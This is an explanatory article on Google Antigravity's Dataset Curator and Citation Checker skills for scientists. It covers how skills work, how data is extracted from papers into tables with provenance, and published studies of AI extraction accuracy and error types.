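# Dataset Curator and Citation Checker in Google Antigravity

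## What did Google add to Antigravity, and what is a skill?

Dataset Curator and Citation Checker are two tools for scientists on Google Antigravity, a platform for running and supervising AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, code and files. With Dataset Curator, an agent collects measurements from scientific papers in a table that records where each value came from. With Citation Checker, an agent checks whether cited papers support the claims they are cited for. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released both on 1 December 2026.

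Mazumdar, Willmore, Cemgil and Welbl (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, announced Dataset Curator and Citation Checker as "literature skills". A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. A plugin is an installable bundle of skills and other tools. Both new skills belong to a plugin called Scientific Literature, and Google DeepMind upgraded that plugin's Paper Finder skill on the same day, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction*.

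Pulling measurements from PDF tables and the multi-tab Excel files that accompany many papers can take weeks. Google DeepMind's main claim for Dataset Curator, Abdullahi reports, is that the skill can cut this to hours. This is the company's own estimate, and it does not cover how many values in the finished table are correct.

### What a skill contains

The skill format came from Anthropic, a competing AI company, as Google acknowledges in its tutorial *Authoring Google Antigravity Skills*. The format is meant to save space in a model's context window, the text the model can take in at one time. The instructions for every available tool take up room there, and unused tools can fill 40,000 to 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to the tutorial, this slows responses, wastes money and confuses the model with irrelevant material.

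A skill keeps most of that text out of the window until the agent needs it. The folder has one required file and some optional subfolders:

- SKILL.md, a text file with the instructions
- scripts, which holds small programs that the agent can run
- references, which holds documentation or templates
- assets, which holds fixed material such as images

SKILL.md has a short header followed by a body. The header gives the skill's name and describes when to use it. Google recommends that the body state the goal and include step-by-step instructions, a few examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a list of things the agent must not do. For example, the tutorial's sample skill for querying a database permits only commands that read data and forbids the agent from printing passwords.

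Suppose a chemist has twelve skills installed and asks for the melting points in a set of papers. At first, the model has only the skills' names and descriptions in its context window. The agent compares the request with the descriptions by meaning rather than exact wording. It picks the skill for extracting data from papers and copies the body of that SKILL.md file into the window. It then follows the instructions, opening a reference file or running a script when a step requires it. When the task is over, the agent removes the loaded material from the window.

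The agent selects a skill by its description, the only part of the skill it searches. Google warns that a phrase like "Database tools" is too vague to work. In scientific use, a poor match could go unnoticed because the agent may still produce a plausible table or verdict from its general abilities, without following the skill's procedure. A user can guard against this by asking the agent which skills are available and naming the right one in the request, as one of the tutorial's sample prompts does.

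### Instructions and scripts

The tutorial builds four small skills for programmers, which differ in how much they leave to the model. One contains only a list of rules for writing the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. Another stores a legal notice in a separate file, because a model might make errors when writing it from memory. A third includes an example input file and the desired output, on the reasoning that models often follow a pattern better than fifty written rules.

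The fourth skill checks whether a database definition meets a set of safety and naming policies. Google's instructions tell the agent to run a program and report the result, and forbid it to look for errors by reading the file itself. A model that judged the file by reading it might approve a definition that looks right but lacks an essential part. The program applies the same tests every time and returns pass or fail.

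This kind of consistency does not guarantee a correct answer, because a script checks only what its author wrote into it. The sample program searches for "DROP TABLE", the command that deletes a table, with a single space between the words. Databases also accept two spaces, so the program would miss that version. It also requires "id" to appear before "PRIMARY KEY" on the same line, so it would reject some valid definitions.

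The distinction matters because work with scientific papers involves both kinds of task. A script can convert units or confirm that every row of a table names a source. To decide whether a paragraph in a paper supports a sentence in a manuscript, the model has to read both, and a skill can only guide how it does so. It is therefore hard to judge a skill's reliability without knowing which of its steps run as code.

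Skills also work alongside the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside systems. The protocol supplies lasting connections to services such as a database, and Google describes skills as the methods for using those connections. A plugin can package skills and connections together. One example is the Google Cloud Developer plugin, which Sugue (2026) covered in November in *Google launches cloud developer plugin for Antigravity*. The plugin gives coding agents current documentation for Google's cloud services and blocks changes that would cost money until the user approves them.

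Anyone can write a skill, so two skills can have the same name. Five days after Google published its Citation Checker, Turner (2026), in *Agent Skill*, published another skill called Citation Checker. The two are separate tools, so results for one don't apply to the other. Turner's skill checks citations and references for consistency and correctness, and produces a ranked list of issues with suggested fixes. As an example of what it catches, Turner describes citing a 2009 paper by Vicens and Bourne when he meant their 2007 paper.

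### From a programming tool to a scientific one

Google first built Antigravity for software development and launched it in 2025 alongside the Gemini 3 Pro model. Kevin Hou, who led product engineering, presented it in a talk that week. AI Engineer's written version of the talk, *Defying Gravity*, describes Antigravity as a code editor, a browser and an Agent Manager, where a developer directs agents and inspects their work. With version 2.0, Google turned the manager into a standalone application for macOS, Linux and Windows. In *Getting Started with Google Antigravity*, Google describes this application as a command center for running several agents in parallel and scheduling tasks.

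Google extended Antigravity into science in May 2026 with Science Skills, a collection that draws on more than 30 life-science databases and tools. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias write that these include UniProt, a database of proteins, and the AlphaFold Database of predicted protein structures. They describe one case in which Google's own researchers used the skills to finish in minutes an analysis that normally takes hours. They write that the analysis led to new insights into how mutations in a gene called AK2 might cause a rare disease.

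At that May launch, Kohli and Matias also introduced Literature Insights, a prototype separate from Antigravity and built on NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a chosen set of documents. It searches the literature and arranges the results in a table for comparing papers, with columns that the user can define. Dataset Curator does a related job in Antigravity, where agents also handle files and run scripts.

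Releases for particular fields followed in the autumn. On 15 October, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, presented a way to search for antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that can kill microbes. The researcher sets the biological goal and the strategy, while the agent queries databases, analyses structures and draws together the literature (IT之家, *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发*, 2026). A model called ProtNLM predicts what a protein does from its amino acid sequence. By mid-October the work had yielded one candidate predicted to act against bacteria that infect the airways, and laboratory tests of it were still under way.

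On 29 October, Google opened a directory where users can find and install plugins from Google and other developers. Google's *Plugin Marketplace in Antigravity* lists a Science plugin among the company's own. On 3 November, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced skills for drug discovery, which search for compounds and propose new ring-shaped molecules with stiffened structures. On 25 November, *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) introduced skills for identifying molecules from laboratory measurements.

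The literature skills arrived six days after that. Unlike the chemistry and biology releases, they could be useful to almost any scientist, because every field has papers and citations. *AI进化速递丨谷歌Antigravity上线终端、Git集成等功能* (江, 2026) reported on 5 December that Google had since added a terminal, integration with the version-control system Git, and more than 80 plugins.

### Do skills improve an agent's work?

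Google measured the effect for the November release. A mass spectrometer measures the masses of charged molecules, and in tandem mode it also breaks them apart and measures the fragments. To identify a molecule from those masses, a chemist searches libraries of known spectra, works out the chemical formula, collects candidate structures from databases and compares each with the measured fragments. Mass Spec Skills let an agent do this with established software.

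*谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具* (杨, 2026) reports results for three models: the lightweight Gemini 3.8 Flash and two frontier models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. With neither skills nor web access, each model identified fewer than 4% of the molecules. With limited web access alone, the two frontier models identified between two-thirds and three-quarters of the spectra, and Flash identified fewer than a quarter. With the skills, all three reached about 97% and generated fewer tokens in each exchange. Flash generated just over a quarter as many, Argon half as many, and Carbon nearly a fifth fewer.

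The jump from 4% to 97% overstates what the instructions contribute, because a model without web access cannot search chemical databases, and the task depends on such searches and on exact mass calculations. The runs with limited web access are a better baseline. The skills still made a large difference compared with those runs, especially for the lightweight model, which caught up with the frontier models. That may be the most useful result for a laboratory with a small budget.

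The test is limited evidence for the literature skills. Google ran it on its own product, and it covers molecules already in a database. 杨 notes that the skills cannot use these spectra alone to distinguish mirror-image molecules, or confirm the structure of a molecule that is in no database. Finding a known molecule also suits software unusually well, because the task has a definite answer and a set procedure. Judging a citation that half supports a claim has neither, so the 97% does not carry over to Citation Checker or Dataset Curator.

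Evidence from outside Google is limited. SkillFoundry, a research project on skills for scientific agents, has results on two genomics tasks, a narrow base for conclusions about skills in general. The makers of the K-Dense skill library state that they ran no task-level evaluation, which would compare how an agent does the same job with and without a skill. Without that comparison, a library's size shows only how many procedures people have written down, not whether they help.

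A single accuracy figure works for a spectrum with one right answer, but a citation checker needs two measures because it can both raise false alarms and miss real problems. Precision is the share of returned or flagged items that are correct. Recall is the share of items the system should have returned or flagged that it actually did return or flag.

In a hypothetical manuscript with 100 citations, 10 do not support their claims. A tool flags 12 citations, including 8 of the 10 bad ones, so its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The author spends time on four citations that were fine, and two bad ones stay in the manuscript. If the tool had flagged all 100, its recall would have been 100% but its precision only 10%, so either number alone can mislead. For a data extraction tool, which is scored on the values in its table, entering wrong values lowers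 precision, and leaving out values that the papers contain lowers recall.

### Access, price and models

To use Google's science skills, a researcher downloads the Antigravity application and adds the relevant plugin. 杨 describes these steps for Mass Spec Skills and says companies can sign in with their Google Cloud credentials. The literature skills are part of an Antigravity plugin, so researchers presumably get them the same way.

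The cost has two parts, the skill files and the use of the model that carries them out. The files in the Science Skills collection are free. *Google DeepMind Science Skills* (2026), a summary from June, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the material, including commercially. Some of the skills need an access key from an outside service, such as OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works. The summary also notes that the collection is not an official Google product, although Google DeepMind released it, which matters for laboratories that need guaranteed support. The June licence does not by itself establish the terms for skills that Google added in December.

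Use of the models depends on the user's Antigravity tier. Google's *Gemini for Science* offers 10,000 scientists the highest usage tier for free. According to 杨, the free access lasts six months, Google is granting it in stages, and applicants must pass an eligibility check. A group that plans to maintain a dataset for years would have to budget for access after the free period.

A skill consists of text and scripts, so the same one can run with different models, as the three in the mass-spectrometry test did. ITBear's *谷歌调整Antigravity模型阵容 明确AGY外部调用边界* (2026) reports that Google has changed the set of models in Antigravity. It also describes terms of service that let developers call Antigravity from other software if they leave Antigravity's code unmodified and use a supported interface. A laboratory could therefore build Antigravity into its own automated process. It would need to record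 which model handled each run, since an accuracy figure from one model may not hold for its replacement.

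## How does Dataset Curator turn papers into a table?

Scientific papers have no standard place for a measurement. A protein's melting temperature may appear in a table, a sentence, a graph or the fourth tab of a spreadsheet. Units and experimental conditions also vary. Dataset Curator has to fit all these values into one table.

Each format makes data hard to extract in a different way. A PDF often stores only the position of each character on the page, so software has to reconstruct the rows and columns. In a spreadsheet, the numbers may be on one tab and their units in a note on another. A value read off a graph is an estimate, which is less accurate when the graph is small. A sentence such as "the mutant melted four degrees lower" is useful only with the melting temperature of the unmutated protein, which may be several pages away.

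*Can AI help discover new food physics?* (Mulhollem, 2026) reports that the properties that determine a food's quality and safety are spread across thousands of papers from several decades. A team led from Penn State University built AgentXtract, a system in which AI agents, guided by human experts, collect these measurements in a searchable database. The database helped the team find physical relationships that nobody had reported before. Such relationships can stay hidden while the values are in separate papers, which is much of the reason for building a table like this.

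People also make mistakes when they do this work by hand. Berardini (2026), in *Advancing FAIR data management through AI-assisted curation of morphological data matrices*, lists typing errors, inconsistent formatting and missing descriptions of the data. The article presents an AI tool for MorphoBank, a public repository of data on the anatomy of living and extinct organisms. Some files there contain only a grid of scores, so a reader can see that a fossil scored 1 in column 12 but not what the column records, such as whether the teeth are serrated. The tool finds the missing names and definitions in the published papers.

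### Finding the papers

A scientist who doesn't already have a set of papers can search for them with the Paper Finder skill. The results depend heavily on which indexes the agent searches, since no index covers every paper. An index is a database of papers' titles, authors and abstracts, and sometimes their full text.

Google DeepMind's Science Skills collection illustrates how much these sources differ. A directory page, skills.sh's *science-skills*, lists separate search skills for five of them:

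- arXiv, which holds preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science
- bioRxiv, which holds preprints in biology
- PubMed and Europe PMC, which cover medicine and the life sciences
- OpenAlex, which covers all fields

These skills are separate from Paper Finder, which may search different sources. A scientist using Paper Finder should ask the agent which indexes it searched and keep the answer with the dataset.

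Search skills also differ in what they can do. According to Tessl's *science-skills*, another directory page, the arXiv skill can search for papers on a subject and download their full text. The bioRxiv skill, which also covers the medical preprint server medRxiv, fetches records by date, then filters them by keyword. Its instructions require a subject category and a period of one to four weeks, because a longer period could make the request time out. An agent would therefore need at least 130 searches to cover ten years in one category. If it searched only the latest month, it could still return a respectable list of papers, and the list wouldn't show that older ones were missing.

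In *Semantic Data Systems*, the computer scientist Juliana Freire (2026) writes that most dataset search systems match a query against a dataset's title, description and tags. These are often incomplete or absent, so the systems miss a large share of datasets. Freire's group built a search engine called Auctus that also examines the data, including the range of values and the places and dates they cover. Similarly, a search of abstracts will miss a paper whose supplementary spreadsheet contains fifty melting temperatures if the abstract never mentions melting temperature.

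Missed papers do the most harm when they differ from the papers that the search finds. Imagine that 200 papers report some quantity and a search finds 160 of them. If the other 40 are a random selection, the average will barely change. But they might be mostly older papers with lower values, averaging 50 where the rest average 60. The dataset would then give an average of 60, although the average of all 200 papers is 58. The general rule is:

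error in the average = share of papers missed × (average of found papers − average of missed papers)

Here the error is 0.2 × (60 − 50), or 2. Accurate extraction cannot correct it, because the missing values never reach the table.

A scientist can estimate the search's recall by checking whether it finds papers they already know contain the measurement. If it finds eight out of ten, the estimated recall is 80%. True recall is probably lower, since the papers a specialist knows tend to be well known and easy to find.

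Google's Paper Finder shares its name with a separate, older tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The University of Tübingen's *AI Research Tool Overview* says Ai2 Paper Finder is free, needs no account and draws on Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, classes Ai2 Paper Finder as "Deep Search", meaning that it runs repeated searches and uses AI to judge the results in depth, which can take minutes or hours. Tay puts Google's Scholar Labs, a search interface for Google Scholar, in the same class.

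### Agreeing on the schema

Dataset Curator begins with a step Abdullahi calls schema alignment, in which the scientist and the agent turn the scientist's research question into a schema for the table. The schema defines the columns, their units, and what counts as one row, and is specific enough to apply to every paper in the set.

Deciding what a row represents may be the hardest part. In a table of melting temperatures, a row could represent a paper, a protein or a single experiment. If each paper gets one row and a study tested a protein in six buffers (solutions that hold acidity steady), the table has to fit six results into one cell or drop five of them. With one row per experiment, that study would fill six rows and might dominate an average. The right choice depends on what the scientist wants to learn, so the agent can't make it from the papers alone.

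Freire's argument helps explain why this step comes first. For decades, database software stored and searched data, while people knew what a column measured and whether two datasets were compatible. This worked less well as researchers increasingly reused data that others had collected, often without knowing the assumptions and conventions behind it.

Language models can do some of this interpretation because they have broad background knowledge and can reason about what a column means, even without a schema prepared in advance. But Freire argues that they are insufficient on their own for reliable work with data. Freire says a sound system also needs ordinary algorithms, a structured workflow, people who validate the decisions, and a written record of those decisions that others can reuse.

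A schema is a record of this kind. Without one, the agent would have to decide again for each paper what counts as a melting temperature. In the third paper it might record the temperature at which a protein begins to unfold, and in the eightieth, the midpoint of unfolding. Both values would look normal in the finished table. A written definition lets the scientist catch the ambiguity before the agent reads any papers, and lets a colleague who inherits the table see what the numbers mean.

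Data curators have reached a similar view from practice. In *Harnessing automation and AI tools to advance data curation*, Macneil (2026) summarises a session that several data repositories and research infrastructures held in London in October. Participants concluded that simple automation and AI both need clearly defined standards, and that human oversight is still essential. They suggested that "AI-supported human curation" might be a more accurate name for the work.

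Freire illustrates a perspective with systems from one research group, and the London session reported professional opinion. Neither includes an experiment comparing tables that agents built with and without an agreed schema. But the reasoning for agreeing on a schema is strong when a table will combine many papers, because an inconsistent definition can ruin a comparison even if the agent copies every number correctly.

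Fixing the schema early can also make the agent miss something important, because the scientist may not know at the start which conditions matter and the agent may look only for the agreed columns. If the scientist realises after 200 papers that salt concentration affects the results, the agent has to go back through all 200. It takes less work to try a draft schema on perhaps five varied papers, including an old one and one with a large spreadsheet, and revise it before starting on the rest.

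The schema should also require a cell to stay blank if the paper does not report the value. Many papers leave out a condition that seemed obvious, and a language model can often fill in a likely value, such as a neutral pH. In the table, that guess would look the same as a reported value.

### From three papers to three rows

This invented example shows the logic of the task rather than a run of Dataset Curator. A scientist wants the melting temperature of one protein, the temperature at which half of its molecules have unfolded. Three papers report it. Paper A gives it in a PDF table in degrees Celsius, Paper B in a spreadsheet in kelvin, and Paper C, an older food industry study, in a sentence in degrees Fahrenheit.

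The scientist decides that one row will stand for one measurement of the unmutated protein, in one buffer and by one method. The schema has these columns:

| Column | Rule |
|---|---|
| Melting temperature | Degrees Celsius, to one decimal place |
| Uncertainty | Degrees Celsius; blank if the paper gives none |
| Buffer | Name and concentration |
| pH | As the paper reports it |
| Method | Fluorescence or calorimetry |
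| Provenance | Paper, exact location and original value |

Paper A's value needs no conversion. For Paper B, the agent subtracts 273.15 from 331.25 K and gets 58.1 °C. The common shortcut of subtracting 273 would give about 58.3 °C, an error too small to notice by eye. For Paper C, it subtracts 32 from 129.2 °F and multiplies the result by 5/9, which gives 54.0 °C.

The uncertainties follow a different conversion rule because they are differences between temperatures. An uncertainty of 0.4 K is also 0.4 °C. Multiplying Paper C's 0.9 °F by 5/9, without first subtracting 32, gives 0.5 °C. The full Fahrenheit formula would wrongly give about −17 °C.

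The finished rows are:

| Paper | Melting temperature (°C) | Uncertainty (°C) | Buffer | pH | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.4 | 0.3 | 20 mM phosphate | 7.4 | Fluorescence |
| B | 58.1 | 0.4 | 50 mM Tris | 8.0 | Calorimetry |
| C | 54.0 | 0.5 | 50 mM citrate | 5.0 | Calorimetry |

Each row also has a provenance entry, which records where the temperature came from and what the agent did to it:

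| Paper | Location | Original value | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Page 4, second table, row "wild type" | 61.4 ± 0.3 °C | None |
| B | Supplementary spreadsheet, tab "Thermal", cell F14 | 331.25 ± 0.40 K | Subtract 273.15 |
| C | Page 6, second paragraph | 129.2 ± 0.9 °F | Subtract 32, multiply by 5/9 |

If 54.0 °C looks too low, the scientist can open Paper C at page 6, find the original figure and repeat the calculation in a minute. Provenance makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. If cell F14 in Paper B held the value for a mutant and F15 the value for the unmutated protein, the agent would have recorded the location accurately but entered the wrong value. The scientist therefore has to check the row's label as well as the number.

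The three values are not comparable even after the units are converted, because the papers used different buffers and methods. Their plain average, 57.8 °C, describes none of the experiments. The pH column can also mislead, because the pH of Tris buffer falls by about 0.03 units for every degree of warming. A solution at pH 8.0 at room temperature would be close to pH 7 by the time the protein melted. A protein chemist would know this and might add a column for the temperature at which each group measured the pH.

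Missing Paper C would raise the average to 59.8 °C and leave the table with no measurement in acid. A reader might then overestimate the protein's stability or not realize that acidity could affect it.

A script can handle the conversions, and the scientist can keep it with the table. Participants in the London session concluded that fixed-rule checks are often enough, and easier to set up than AI. But the scientist can't rely on a fixed rule to tell whether an old paper's "coagulation point" is a melting temperature, and so should see such cases before they enter the table.

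### Checking the table as a whole

Some errors are visible only when rows are compared. If a fourth paper, a review article, repeated Paper A's figure of 61.4 °C, an agent that read each paper separately would extract the number correctly from both, but the table would count one experiment twice. Two papers might also use different names for the same protein, or the same name for versions from different species.

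This problem is the subject of Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Document-to-Database*. They argue that extraction is local, because a model reads one passage at a time, while a database has rules that must hold across all its entries. A model that extracts everything in one pass often produces output that is inconsistent and hard to audit. They write the task as

(F, E, Σ) → D

where F is the collection of documents, E is the schema, Σ is the set of rules and D is the finished database. In the melting-temperature example, F is the three papers and E is the list of columns. Σ could include rules that every row has a provenance entry, that pH lies between 0 and 14, and that no experiment appears twice.

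Their system, DataMosaic, is separate from Google's. It extracts values, tests them against the rules, and either repairs the entries that fail or goes back to the documents, repeating this cycle as it builds the database. The method starts with an existing schema, so the research does not show how well a scientist and an agent can write one together. It does show that the schema is useful after extraction begins, because software needs written rules to test the table against.

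Such rules catch only some mistakes. If an agent misread 61.4 as 64.1, the value would still be a plausible temperature with a valid location, so it would pass every test in the example. Someone would have to compare it with the paper to catch the error.

### Do weeks become hours?

That comparison takes time, which could affect whether weeks of work shrink to hours, as Google DeepMind estimates. The saving depends on the number of papers and how much of the finished table the scientist checks. An estimate for an imaginary project shows how much the saving can vary.

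Assume 100 papers with 20 values each, or 2,000 values in all. If a person needs three minutes to find, convert and enter each one, the job takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Assume also that an agent fills the table overnight without supervision. The scientist's time then goes mostly into checking:

| Way of checking | Time per value | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Every value, with exact locations | 30 seconds | About 17 hours |
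| Every value, with only the paper's name | 2 minutes | About 67 hours |
| One value in ten, with exact locations | 30 seconds | Under 2 hours |

On these assumptions, "weeks to hours" is plausible, and much of the saving comes from exact provenance. If the table named only the paper, a full check would take two-thirds as long as doing the work by hand. Checking a sample is by far the fastest option, but it leaves most errors in place and only estimates how many there are.

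The estimate leaves out the time spent agreeing on the schema and gathering the papers, which a scientist would need with or without an agent. For a dozen papers, this preparation could take longer than the extraction, so the tool might save little time. It should save more time on hundreds of papers with similar tables, because one schema works for all of them. To measure the time saved properly, researchers would have to give the same papers to people working with and without the tool, include the time spent checking, and compare the errors left in each table.

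## How accurately can AI extract data from papers?

A table made in hours instead of weeks is useful only if most of its values are right. Researchers have measured the accuracy of other systems that do similar work in anatomy, medicine and materials science. They did not test Google's tool, but their results give scientists some idea of what to expect and which mistakes to look for.

### MatrixCurator

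Berardini presents MatrixCurator, a tool for restoring missing descriptions of anatomical features in MorphoBank's files. It uses LangGraph to coordinate its language models and DSPy to adjust their instructions.

*How an intern used LLMs to recover missing information* (Morton, 2026) reports that MorphoBank had received 595 files without these descriptions from another repository, the Paleobiology Database. Staff could add the descriptions by hand, but this was slow because papers present them in many different ways.

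The developers tested the extraction step alone, giving each model one attempt with no curator to correct the output. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini, averaged 91.82% accuracy, while open-source models reached only 25.09% and 30.06%. Morton does not give the number of papers in the test or a score for people doing the same task, so the result does not show whether the tool is more accurate than a curator.

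MorphoBank has since used MatrixCurator on more than 400 papers, with over 35,000 entries. If the test accuracy held for all of them, about 2,900 entries would have been wrong at first. Curators check every description against the paper before it enters the repository, and checking is quicker than typing the description by hand. MatrixCurator's task is narrower than Dataset Curator's because it involves descriptions rather than measurements with units and experimental conditions.

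### DataMosaic

DataMosaic tests extracted values against written rules to catch errors that a single reading can miss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a short financial report in which Alpha Holdings began the year with cash of "18,524 (in thousand)" and ended with 32,368,000. A language model copied both numbers but ignored the words in brackets. One of the database's rules requires cash at the end of the year to be less than ten times cash at the beginning. With the copied numbers the ratio is about 1,747, so the entry fails. Multiplying the first number by 1,000 reduces the ratio to 1.7.

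Other rules catch mistakes in how the companies are linked. The model recorded two companies as investing in each other, which the rules forbid. It also left out an indirect holding that followed from two other holdings. A rule can therefore reveal a missing entry if other entries imply it.

Zhang and colleagues tested DataMosaic on several datasets against strong existing systems for building databases from documents. They report that it substantially reduced rule violations and improved accuracy across the database. The gain in accuracy is the more important result, because a system that repairs entries until they satisfy the rules will have fewer violations even if some repairs are wrong. For example, an incorrect opening balance of 20,000,000 would pass the cash test.

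Measuring this kind of accuracy requires documents for which every correct entry is known. *Beyond Tables* (2026) describes a benchmark with 42 sets of documents and databases, containing 41,935 cells in all. Its makers used AI to write documents from finished databases, checked that the database could be recovered from each document, and rewrote the documents that failed. This makes the answer key reliable but removes much of the ambiguity found in real papers, so scores on the benchmark may be higher than a scientist would get in practice.

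A second reading can help even without formal rules. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a clinical table with 12 rows of results for patient subgroups. In a single pass, a model made errors in eight rows and omitted two. The same model extracted the table correctly within a system that proposed values and then reread the PDF to correct them. This is only one table, but the difference came from the procedure.

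### How does AI compare with human extractors?

Most comparisons come from systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question, usually in medicine. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, tested two models on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Each model had to fill in 48 fields per study, 384 in all. Two medical students independently extracted the reference answers and settled their differences, and a surgical resident checked the result.

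GPT-5.2 got 328 fields fully right and Gemini 3 Pro got 326, or about 85% each. GPT-5.2 took 27 minutes and Gemini 3 Pro took 36, and together they cost $3.22. The grading was strict. For example, an answer that gave the number of patients but not the percentage counted as only partially correct. Most errors were minor omissions.

Vivekanantha and colleagues also report that at least one model was fully right in 95.1% of fields, and they recommend using two models together. Their results table does not support that figure, because the categories in which at least one model was fully right add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. In another 43 fields, both models were wrong or both were incomplete. Someone who checked only the fields where the models disagreed could miss many of these errors.

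*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared complete data-extraction workflows in six ongoing reviews. In the AI-assisted workflow, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. Assessors did not know which workflow had produced the results. Vivekanantha and colleagues cite 91% accuracy and a time saving for the AI-assisted workflow. That figure covers the model and the person together, so some errors remained even after a human check.

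Accuracy varies widely in other studies. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, the AI averaged 72.93% accuracy and made at least one error in every study it extracted. About a quarter of the cost values were wrong. In materials science, *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) compared a model's output with 11,967 data points from 30 papers and found accuracy above 90% for the vast majority of papers.

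The kind of data explains part of this spread. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies about treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For background information, such as a study's design and participants, the models made no error in 82% to 92% of cells. For clinical outcomes, such as deaths, the range was 28% to 81%. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap is a reason to distrust a single average for a whole table. Which kind of data is hardest also varies between studies. In the health economics study, the AI did worst on study characteristics and best on patients' use of healthcare.

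Instructions matter too. *EviStreams* (2026) reports that across four sets of clinical papers, changing the model or the extraction process moved F1 by only a few points. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

How the researchers specified the task made much more difference. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), customised instructions raised recall by up to 15%. Oami and colleagues found that adding general advice to the prompt, such as telling the model to think step by step or review its answer, had only modest effects in most cases. Explaining what a particular field means seems to help more, which supports agreeing on a schema before extraction. However, the open-source results for MatrixCurator suggest that a good specification may not make up for a weak model.

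### How often do people make mistakes?

Human extraction also contains errors, so it is an imperfect standard for judging AI. In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) reviewed research on systematic reviews and found extraction error rates of up to 50%, though only four of the included studies measured how often errors occurred. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of about 30% for one person working alone, regardless of experience.

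The 30% figure includes any small discrepancy from the reference answer, even one that would not affect a conclusion. Comparing it with the 15% of fields that GPT-5.2 did not get fully right doesn't show that AI makes half as many mistakes as people, because the papers, fields and definitions of an error differ. A fair comparison needs people and AI to work on the same papers under the same grading rules, as in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues.

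The reference answers in these tests are usually better than one person's work because several people have reconciled them, so a model can fall short of the reference and still match a typical individual. The reference can also be wrong. When Oami and colleagues found problems in the human data, they went back to the original papers and corrected the reference where necessary. Without that step, a test would count a model's correct answers as errors where the reference is wrong.

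### What kinds of errors does AI make?

Missed values are often the most common type of error. In the sepsis study, they made up 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data, depending on the model. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* also found that all the models it tested had high precision but poor recall, because they left out key information. The health economics study is an exception, with more incorrect values than missing ones.

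Unit errors include omitted units, faulty conversions and overlooked notes like "in thousand". *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) describes a manual check of 120 extracted records about polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, and reports that 113 had the right unit. The check covered only records the system had produced, so it measured precision and could not detect measurements the system had missed.

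A model can also copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong sample or condition. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark built from alloy research, includes a paper that describes four versions of a material, three of which are its main samples. When the paper mentions "the other two", a reader has to work out which of the four it means. In another case, a model that standardised the labels after extraction recorded a strength as tensile (measured by pulling), although the researchers had measured it by compressing the alloy.

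Data in figures is hard to extract because the numbers may not be printed anywhere. In *From Papers to Property Tables*, the papers with lower accuracy were mainly those where the model had to read values from graphs. People also find this hard, and normally use special software to measure the position of each point.

Invented values are less common, but they can look normal. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues compared data extracted by ChatGPT and Elicit, an AI research assistant, with data extracted by two people. Precision, recall and F1 were between 88.8% and 92.2%. The researchers found seven invented values, 4% of the extracted data. When a paper described a feature without listing its possible states, MatrixCurator sometimes invented plausible labels.

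### Which errors does a link to the source reveal?

How much a link helps depends on the error:

| Error | What the scientist finds at the source |
|---|---|
| Invented value | The value is not there, so the error is easy to spot |
| Wrong unit | The number matches, but a heading or note gives another unit |
| Wrong row or condition | The number matches, and only the row label, caption or methods section shows the problem |
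| Misread figure | There is a graph but often no printed number, so the scientist has to measure it again |
| Missed value | There is no link to open |

A blank cell can mean that the paper does not report the value or that the agent failed to find it, and the table does not show which. If the agent missed a whole experiment, the table does not have even a blank cell for it. To find these omissions, someone has to read the paper and look for data missing from the table, which takes much longer than following links.

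The link between a value and its source text may be missing or wrong. *ReviewPilot* (2026) tests a system of several agents for systematic reviews and counts how often an answer is correct and comes with at least one excerpt that software can locate in the paper. The system did so for 70% to 71% of fields, compared with 53% to 56% for a model with a single prompt, but its F1 was less than two points higher. Two tables can therefore be almost equally accurate while one is much easier to check. An excerpt that software can locate may still not support the value, so someone has to read it.

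### What would 97% accuracy mean for a table?

Suppose an agent fills a table of 500 rows and 8 columns with 97% accuracy, which is higher than most of the results above. Of the 4,000 cells, 120 would be wrong.

A row is fully correct only if all eight of its cells are. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one cell does not make a mistake in another more likely, the share of fully correct rows is:

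0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

About 392 rows would be correct, and 108 would contain at least one error. The share falls quickly as accuracy per cell declines:

| Accuracy per cell | Wrong cells | Rows fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | 92% |
| 97% | 120 | 78% |
| 92% | 320 | 51% |
| 85% | 600 | 27% |
| 73% | 1,080 | 8% |

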